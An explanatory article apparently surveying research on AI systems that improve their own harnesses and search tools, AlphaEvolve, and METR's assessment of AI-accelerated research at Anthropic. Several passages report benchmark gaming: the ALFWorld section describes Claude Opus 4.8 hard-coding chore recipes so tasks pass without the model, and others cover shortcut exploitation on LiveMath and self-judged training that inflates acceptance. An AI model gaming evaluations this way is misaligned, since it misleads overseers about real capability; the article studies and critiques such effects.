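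Early progress predicted the final score, so Gupta and colleagues started several harnesses at once, stopped the weak ones and gave their remaining budget to the strong ones. This beat both picking a harness at random and splitting the budget evenly. It is also close to the control missing from the EvoX experiments, because it shows that choosing among ready-made methods during a search can help even when no model invents new ones.

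### A new harness or five attempts?

The same questions apply to loops that rewrite a whole harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied a method called Agentic Harness Engineering, which revises an agent's prompts, tools and memory after each round of tasks. They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowed every method five rounds or attempts per task. In one experiment, the agents could use each task's tests to check their work and choose an answer. In the other, they had to judge their own work. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved with three models:

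| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Evolved harness | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness adapted to each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Wang and colleagues report first-attempt success of 69.7 for the evolved harness and 82.0 for parallel sampling, but the 82.0 counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests. In the last column, which gives a fairer comparison, the evolved harness is 3 points behind parallel sampling and 8 points behind sequential refinement.

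Parallel sampling also needs tests that can identify a correct answer, which people often don't have when they give an agent a new task. Without tests, its lead over the initial harness fell to about 4 points. This simple control still did better than the evolved harness, which did slightly worse than the initial one.

Unlike extra attempts, an evolved harness is supposed to be reusable. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others and tried it on the remaining 34. The harness's benefit, which was already small, disappeared on these new tasks. The average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution, with one model gaining 1.2 points, one losing 1.4 and one staying the same. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points. The search was also short, with five rounds compared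 with the 99 proposals in AIDE².

### When a better agent pays for itself

A real improvement may still cost too much to find. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, measured this cost for a system in which one agent designs others to answer questions. The total cost of a designed agent is C₀ + n·C, where C₀ is the design cost, n is the number of questions and C is the cost of answering each question.

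Suppose the old agent costs 10 cents a question and gets half of them right, so each correct answer costs 20 cents. A new agent costs $300 to design and 11 cents a question to run, and it gets 60% right. Including the design cost, its correct answers become cheaper than the old agent's only after 30,000 questions. If it cost 13 cents a question, they would never become cheaper, because each would cost nearly 22 cents even without the design cost.

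In the real experiments, the designed agents made up for the cost of designing them after about 15,000 questions on two datasets and never did on the other two. Stronger models may have changed these figures since 2025. An improver in an outer loop would have to recover its cost much sooner, because the loop may use it for only a few dozen rounds before replacing it.

El and colleagues also tested whether the designer learned from its earlier work. On held-out questions, the original agents averaged 49.0%. The designed agents averaged 52.2% when the designer saw all its earlier designs, 55.9% when it saw none and 55.2% when it saw only the best. Showing the designer only its best designs was better than showing it everything, but on these questions it was no better than starting afresh each time, and a process that doesn't benefit from its earlier work is unlikely to accelerate.

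### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much of an evolved harness's gain comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computation. The researchers create a version of the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, and a version of the evolved harness without shortcuts such as stored answers or rules that work only because of how the benchmark was built. An AI agent proposes the changes and a person reviews them.

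If S is a harness's score on the tasks used for the search, the three parts are:

- Overfitting: O = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)
- Extra computation: T = S(original with more computation) − S(original)
- Remainder: G = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computation)

Together, O, T and G make up the whole gain. In one case, a harness evolved for a small Qwen model solved 13 more of 48 software problems from SWE-bench, a gain of 27.1 percentage points. The harness warned against patches that added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches in this benchmark are usually short. Removing the warning reduced the gain by 23%, or about 3 problems.

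The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. When Ding and colleagues gave the original harness three attempts at each task instead of two, it recovered another 23% of the gain. The remaining 54%, about 7 tasks, came from features that could help elsewhere, such as telling the agent when an edit had not changed any file.

Most other cases were worse. On average, across the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on the useful part, because the audit can miss shortcuts.

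The most extreme example came from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. For the smallest model, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the search set without calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, had added fixed recipes for each chore, such as taking an item to the fridge to cool it, and a table of where to find objects. This is an excellent program for playing ALFWorld and needs much less compute than a language model, but it would be useless for almost anything else.

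This harness still solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because those games follow the same rules and put objects in the same sorts of places. Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can therefore miss this kind of overfitting. LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, has a similar flaw. Some questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option is correct every time it appears, in both the search and held-out questions. All three methods that Ding and colleagues tested learned to choose it.

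The 54% average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 settings used ALFWorld or LiveMath. In the five SWE-bench settings, the remainder averaged about 90%. But two of those five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out problems, even though the audit had found no overfitting or extra computation in either. Some of their apparent gain may have been luck.

### Favoring changes that transfer

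*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that tries to avoid overfitting by restricting which changes the loop proposes and keeps. The name stands for "regularized recursive self-improvement". In machine learning, regularization means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Early proposals can combine several edits, but later ones must be smaller to make it easier to see which edit helped. Before a proposal is tested, a language model checks it and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other benchmark-specific details. The system also runs the original harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. If a change appears to raise the score by more than this variation, it can increase the cost only in proportion to the gain. The system marks parts for removal when they stop helping.

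In the main comparison, the system improved a harness using 120 legal tasks. Xia and colleagues then tested it on 40 unseen legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Unseen legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
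| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

RRSI gained the least on the tasks it searched with and the most on the other benchmarks. Four earlier methods did the opposite, and the best of them averaged only 40.6 on the other benchmarks. In engineering design, where simulators rather than language models do the grading, RRSI gained 4.3 points on a benchmark it had not used.

This is good evidence that evolved harnesses can help with unfamiliar work. The main weakness is that RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens than the original, and Xia and colleagues did not test the original with the same number. The unrestricted version used even more tokens and gained only 0.6 points, so using more tokens is not enough by itself. But the original might have closed some of the gap if it had used the extra tokens well, such as for independent refinement.

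As with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, people designed these improvements to the outer loop.

### Tasks that leave room for a better tool

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could improve results on Terminal-Bench only a little. A basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model itself. So they also tested the agent on long games with unfamiliar rules, where it could keep revising its harness as it played. The control was sequential refinement with a fixed harness.

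In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how efficient it is compared with people. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, an increase of about 80% for each. Letting the agents change only their memory produced less than half of the gain. The agents also wrote tools for themselves, such as one that compared two images of the game to see what had changed.

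The gains were smaller in five strategy and adventure games from EdgeBench, where each agent had 12 hours. The average score rose by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall, but scores fell slightly in a few of the games.

In these experiments, a better harness beat a strong control given the same number of actions or hours, and the starting harnesses were already good. But the agents adapted to one game at a time, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a harness from one game helped with another. The agents may also have used extra computation to write tools, which a limit on actions doesn't account for.

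A better harness was probably worthwhile in the games because the agents still had a lot to gain, could reuse what they learned many times in the same task, and kept getting feedback on what had worked. Contest problems like those in ALE-Bench are similar, since an agent can keep improving its program and gets a new score each time. A search tool can contribute much less on short tasks that the model either can or can't do.

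Improving a search tool has only some of these features. It is a long task with plenty of room for new ideas, and its lessons could help in later rounds. But the feedback is slow and noisy, so an agent that improves quickly in a game with instant feedback may improve much more slowly in an outer loop.

### What a false gain does to the next round

Noisy feedback also lets through changes that only seem to help. Suppose every proposed change makes an agent 5 points worse, and chance moves each measured difference by about 5 points. About one proposal in six will still appear to be an improvement, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points. If the loop tests one proposal per round on fresh tasks and keeps every apparent improvement, then after twenty rounds the recorded gains will total about 8 points, while the agent will have become about 16 points worse.

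Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show mathematically that a self-improvement loop can keep getting worse while reporting only gains. They also ran loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In some runs, they scored every candidate rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, because the original instructions were only a sentence long. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

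These loops used the same questions in every round, as most systems do. In the main study, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. Reusing questions may also help, because a lucky score that makes the loop reject real improvements can also make it reject more bad changes.

The agents in the main study did not steadily get worse, so the twenty-round example shows a risk rather than the usual outcome. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't reliably lead to better final agents. More questions led to larger real gains in a question-sorting task but not in school mathematics.

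Hu and Tang kept the procedure for proposing changes fixed, so a bad rewrite could affect only the answers and the examples of failure that the model saw next. In a closed loop, where the system also rewrites that procedure, a bad rewrite could make the next proposals worse too, as happened in STOP with GPT-3.5.

False gains can also make a loop appear to accelerate when it doesn't. If each round adds a little more luck to the score, the score will rise faster than the agent's real ability. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop never uses removes this bias on average, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. That is accurate enough to expose a false gain of 15 points, but finding out whether one round gained 2 points and the next gained 3 would take far more questions.

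## Search tools that speed up their own base model: AlphaEvolve and the AI companies

Systems that rewrite only a harness leave the base model unchanged, so the model's ability eventually limits what they can achieve. A search tool can raise that limit by improving how engineers train or run the model it calls. If it finds a way to train the model with 10% less computing, the company can use the saving for a longer training run. The next model may then write slightly better candidates, and the same search tool may find more savings. Running the model more efficiently helps sooner, because the current model can immediately generate more candidates with the same amount of computing.

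This wider loop allows more improvement, but each round takes much longer because it includes training a new model. People decide which discoveries to use and when to start training, so the loop can't run without them.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and provides an evaluator. The cycle is much like EvoX's. A Gemini model edits a program from a database, drawing on a few others for ideas, and the new program goes into the database with its scores.

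AlphaEvolve used two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. AlphaEvolve ran easy tests on new programs first and harder tests only on the promising ones, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.

AlphaEvolve can also search for search methods. On many mathematical problems, it evolved search programs and gave each one a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. The early winners were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones at refining answers that were already good. As in EvoX, these methods worked on the answers, not on AlphaEvolve itself. The prompt is the only part of its own search that AlphaEvolve revises. The model writes some of the instructions, and the system keeps the ones that work.

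On a matrix-multiplication problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues turned off this prompt revision, made every edit start from the original program, or used only a small model. The small-model result matters most for the wider loop, which can work only if better models make AlphaEvolve better. But the gap between a small model and a mixture that includes a large one is far bigger than any gap AlphaEvolve's own savings would create.

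### A faster kernel and a 1% shorter training run

Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. The kernel that does this splits each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and the details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided the work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its results incorrect.

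Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half to check the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Together, these two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to improve many parts of the training code to make training much faster.

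The saving in engineers' time was larger. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel went from several months of work to a few days. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the old time as weeks. Either way, engineers could tune more kernels than before or work on other things.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel by 32%, which is used to run a model. It simplified a chip circuit too, but this was less valuable because other design software independently found the same change.

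### Recovering wasted computers

Another discovery gave Google more computing capacity. Its data centers constantly assign jobs to machines, and a machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that reduces this waste. It gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The job tends to go to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalize any imbalance between c and m, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up both resources at a similar rate.

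Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 40 GB free scores −2.4, and one with 20 processors and 10 GB free scores about −9. On the second machine, the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. At Google's scale this is worth a lot of money, but the share stays about the same over time.

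### What a 1% saving compounds to

The 1% cut in training time is a single result, and nobody knows whether AlphaEvolve could repeat it for every new model. If it could, ten generations of models would bring the training cost down to about 90% of what it was. Halving the cost would take 69 generations, or more than 34 years with a new generation every six months. Larger savings would compound much faster:

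| Saving per generation | Cost after ten generations | Generations needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | about 69 |
| 5% | 60% | about 14 |
| 10% | 35% | about 7 |
| 20% | 11% | about 3 |

Forethought estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, a 1% saving equals about two and a half days of ordinary progress.

Steady savings of 1% are also not acceleration. But with gains this small, even perfect feedback would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a 1% gain in training efficiency made AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding the next gain. The second saving would then be 1.01%, the third about 1.02% and the tenth about 1.10%. The ten savings would add up to about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 10 without feedback.

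Novikov and colleagues were similarly modest, calling the gains "moderate" and writing that the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve took months. They also suggested improving the next base model more directly, by training it to produce on its own the kind of answers that the current one reaches only with AlphaEvolve's help. That could improve the model by much more than a 1% saving would.

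### AlphaEvolve after a year

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes uses ranging from physics to electricity grids. According to a summary on daily.dev, AlphaEvolve improved circuit designs for Google's next generation of AI chips. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a transformer, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to train one kind of model four times as fast.

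The last two gains are much larger than the 1% gain in Gemini's training, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned that code heavily. They show this kind of search can be very valuable, but Klarna's faster training doesn't improve the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve calls. The chip designs do feed back into the loop, but slowly, since designing a chip can take years.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

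Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, covers a much wider range of ways AI helps to build AI than searching for faster code. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

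In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, the number would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which Greenblatt considered very unlikely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects.

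One of Anthropic's tests closely resembles the work of a search tool. Each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

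This is a large improvement in less than a year. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be optimized, and that real training would speed up far less. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain shows how much smaller the speed-up can be when the starting code is already good.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

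Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for Claude. Anthropic asked different models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A judge model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

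Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, but this doesn't follow. If people keep doing 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 20, and progress would accelerate only while AI was taking over the other 95%. Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

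### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In November, METR published an outside assessment based on data that Anthropic doesn't normally share. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

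The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
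| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

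Even if the pace did double, it may not still be rising. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the first period and by 19 in the second. The pace could have jumped to 19 and stayed there, perhaps because of one new training method, or it could have climbed steadily from 14 to 24, which also averages 19. Only the steady climb would be continuing acceleration, but the two averages would be the same in either case.

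METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. A simple split of the increase from 1 to 1.9 attributes about 0.7 to AI and about 0.2 to everything else. METR considers AI's share very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

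### What the redactions hide

The strongest reason for doubt is that outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions include METR's grounds for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they also include the analysis of what might slow progress down.

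Salvaggio also raised the redactions. The evidence doesn't fit very well with any further suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to impress investors. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same report, so Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than METR's reading of its data.

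Anthropic may have had a reason to be cautious, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A better sceptical argument is that the estimate depends on which models METR counts. Mowshowitz points out that newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company might test its unreleased models differently from its released ones, and outsiders can't repeat those tests. But the released models alone suggested a sudden improvement with Mythos, so including the internal models changes the estimated size and timing of the speed-up more than it changes the evidence that there was one.

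The redactions weaken METR's 80% figure much more than its estimate of the pace, because the 80% is a guess whose reasons are hidden. The estimate of the pace rests on a published index and a stated method. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

### How much more productive would researchers have to be?

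Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, all the extra speed has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they now have to improve 3 times as fast for the total to double. If they accounted for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

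Better algorithms come from researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, and doing *x* times as much work with the same computing gives only √*x* times the progress. Making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then take 6 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

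The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but both are unreliable. The staff reports have the same problems as the surveys, and the calculation depends heavily on computing's share of research input. If that share is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed from OpenAI's spending, researchers would have to do 16 to 27 times as much work. That is hard to believe, so either the share is smaller or Anthropic also had more computing for experiments.

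Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had more. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour, including work done by AI, and C is computing for research. To make progress 2.5 times as fast with the same C, L would have to grow 5.3 times. If C grew in step with L, both would only have to grow 2.5 times. Tadepalli concludes that once we count the extra computing, AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%.

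This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can spend much more on experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli's conclusion depends on Anthropic having acted on the incentive. Anthropic knows how much computing its researchers use, and publishing that figure would help a great deal in checking whether it did.

A software-only explosion would have to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, so a speed-up that needed extra computing is weaker evidence for it. When explaining the past year, though, it is reasonable to credit AI with the extra computing too, on the grounds that faster researchers made it worth buying.

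### Three links in the loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson asks what the assessment implies for such an explosion and divides the loop into three links. Better models have to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and more research has to produce better models.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it seemed, because a moderate improvement in models apparently led to a large increase in useful labour. The second is somewhat stronger, because a shortage of computing didn't stop the pace from doubling. The third is slightly stronger, because some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made models easier to improve.

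The argument about the second link assumes that only labour grew faster. If Tadepalli is right that computing for experiments also grew faster, the past year is much weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply of computing. Whether r is above 1 in the growth model would then be almost as uncertain as before.

Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but thinks that progress after that "could go either way". Davidson's view seems to fit the evidence better, since METR measured one change of pace and an intelligence explosion would require many more. Forecasters should still take the change seriously because, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

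### Separating search tools from everything else

None of the evidence from Anthropic is specifically about search tools. Claude writes features, reviews code, investigates crashes and runs experiments. METR's estimate combines the effects of this work with those of computing, staff and new training methods.

Staff numbers are probably the least important of these. Cotra describes the human workforce as growing at about its old rate, which can't explain a faster pace. Computing may be much more important, as Tadepalli argues. The effect of better base models is clearest in Anthropic's speed test, where the task stayed the same and newer models raised the result from 3 to 52. If the harness around Claude also improved during that year, it accounts for some of the gain.

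For better search tools, the best evidence still comes from experiments like AIDE², where a new harness helped several different models. Those experiments don't show how much a better search tool would speed up the training of a base model. A company could measure this by combining old and new search tools with old and new models, then giving each pair the same slow training programs and the same budget. The results might look like these made-up savings in training time:

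| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old search tool | 10% | 20% |
| New search tool | 12% | 26% |

Here the new search tool adds 2 points with the old model and 6 with the new one. The new model adds 10 points with the old search tool and 14 with the new one, so the model contributes more, but each improvement also adds more when combined with the other. If the company tested only the old pair and the new pair, it would see a 16-point rise and couldn't tell how much came from the search tool.

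To find out how much search tools contribute to real progress, the company would also have to record which changes to its training code came from a search, how much computing time each one saved and how much the search used. It could then remove those changes from a small training run and measure how much slower the run became. Assigning the old and new search tools to research projects at random would show whether the new one also helps with work other than speeding up code.

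The final step would be to test the feedback. Engineers could train two small models on the same budget, one with the old training code and one with the improved code, and run the same search tool with each. If the tool found larger savings with the model from the improved code, the loop through the base model would be working. A 1% difference in training efficiency would be far too small to show up in such a test, so the company would need to accumulate many savings first.

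## What observations would count against acceleration

A loop that rewrites only the search tool can finish a round in hours or days, so researchers could find out whether it accelerates much sooner than with a loop that also trains new base models. They would first need to agree on what counts as evidence, because claims about these loops vary widely in strength.

### Three versions of the claim

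The weakest claim is that improved search tools make better improvers. If so, a later improver would gain more than an earlier one when both start with the same agent and budget. A stronger claim is that this advantage lasts for several generations, without the earlier improver eventually catching up. The strongest claim is acceleration, where progress per dollar rises with each generation. This requires improvers to get better faster than improvements get harder to find.

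| Claim | Would support it | Would refute it | Would settle nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better improvers | Later improvers win swap tests on held-out tasks | Later improvers do no better at equal cost, over many runs | The new agent scores higher on ordinary tasks |
| Lasting advantage | Later improvers stay ahead for several generations | The original improver catches up while there is still room to improve | One successful transfer to a new task |
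| Acceleration | Gain per dollar keeps rising because of better improvers, with all costs counted | Gain per dollar keeps falling while there is still room to improve | A few good rounds, or scores that rise faster on the tasks used in the search |

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves a language model by changing its training data, its harness and its weights. An improver decides which kind of change to make next and how to look for it. After each round, another program revises the improver. In the second round, Tan and colleagues gave the original and revised improvers the same system and budget. The revised improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9, which supports the weakest of these claims.

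After five rounds, the path with revised improvers had gained 26.2 points and the path without them 20.7. The lead grew in every round, but the gain per round fell on both paths even though every round had the same budget, which counts against acceleration.

The lead also grew more slowly in later rounds. It was 2.3 points after the second round and 5.5 after the fifth, so the last three rounds added about 1.1 points each. This doesn't prove that the revised improvers were becoming less effective, because by then they were working on a better system, where gains may be harder to find. Tan and colleagues also kept the cost of revising the improver in a separate budget, and including it would make the advantage per dollar smaller.

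### Why scores alone prove so little

A rising benchmark score is weak support for all three claims, because an improver that never changes can produce one, and so can luck. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tests 99 useless rewrites and accepts each one that scores higher than everything before it. If chance alone determines the scores, the first rewrite has a one in two chance of beating the original, the second has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. On average, the loop accepts 4.2 of these rewrites, and its recorded score rises each time.

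Srikanth and colleagues report three complete runs of AIDE², which accepted seven, four and two rewrites, an average of 4.3. Luck alone would produce about that many, so the evidence that the main run improved the agent comes from the held-out benchmarks, not from the number of accepted rewrites.

Longer waits between accepted rewrites don't show that an improver is running out of ideas. In the loop with useless rewrites, about 3.5 of the 4.2 acceptances come in the first half of the run, only because the score to beat keeps rising.

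Even held-out tasks can mislead if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the search. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judgments. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

A plateau is weak evidence against acceleration if the benchmark is nearly saturated. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and halves its failures in every round. Its score rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about 6, even though the agent makes the same proportional progress each time. Close to 100%, scores differ too little to separate strong improvers from mediocre ones.

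A plateau means more if another harness with the same base model and budget has scored much higher on the same tasks, because we know there is room to improve. Researchers can also measure how much of its budget an agent uses to reach a fixed score, since that amount can keep falling after its top score has stopped rising.

### Results that would count against acceleration

The clearest evidence against acceleration would be that newly promoted improvers do no better than their predecessors with the same resources. If improvers don't get better, the loop cannot speed itself up, and all three claims fail for it.

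The few direct comparisons so far mostly favor the later improver. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, four of the studies that claimed a better improver had made this comparison properly, and three of them found that the later improver did better. In the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the base model. Four studies are limited evidence, especially since researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. A tie between earlier and later improvers would be good evidence against better improvers only if it came from enough runs to rule out a useful advantage, and the ignition test was too small for that.

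If the gain per dollar kept falling even though the loop replaced its improver every round, that would count against acceleration specifically. The improvers might still be getting better, but too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe a possible example, ECG-RSI, which trains models to read heart recordings and revises how it generates the training data. Over three rounds, its gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points. Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, but a longer decline on tasks with plenty of room for improvement would be hard to reconcile with acceleration.

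An improver's advantage could also vanish on held-out tasks. Agents' own gains often shrink on such tasks. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on the coding tasks that guided its search, but the same harness gained only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks. To test an improver, researchers could have it improve an agent it has never edited, then grade that agent on new tasks. If the advantage disappears, the improver has probably learned the weaknesses of one agent or one benchmark, which would be of little use in later rounds, once the agent had changed.

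Progress might also follow changes in the base model rather than in the search tools. Suppose a company's agents improve sharply whenever it installs a new model and hardly at all in between, however often they rewrite their search tools. Overall progress might still be accelerating, but better search tools would not be the cause unless they had helped to train the new models.

Finally, evaluation may determine how long each round takes. AIDE² needed about two hours per proposal, and Srikanth and colleagues report that evaluating a candidate took far more resources than proposing it. The system made about 14 proposals for every rewrite it accepted. If every proposal were accepted, the loop would run about 14 times as fast. Any further speedup would require larger improvements or faster tests.

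Tests may take longer as the improvements get smaller. Liu and colleagues also point out in their November survey of the field that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. If better improvers never reduced the time between improvements of a given size, the loop would not be speeding up, even if each one cost less.

### An experiment that could settle the question

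More data from ordinary runs wouldn't show whether later improvers are better, because the improver and the agent it works on change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Repeating the same run a thousand times would give the same misleading result. Researchers have to test each improver on agents it did not work on in the original run.

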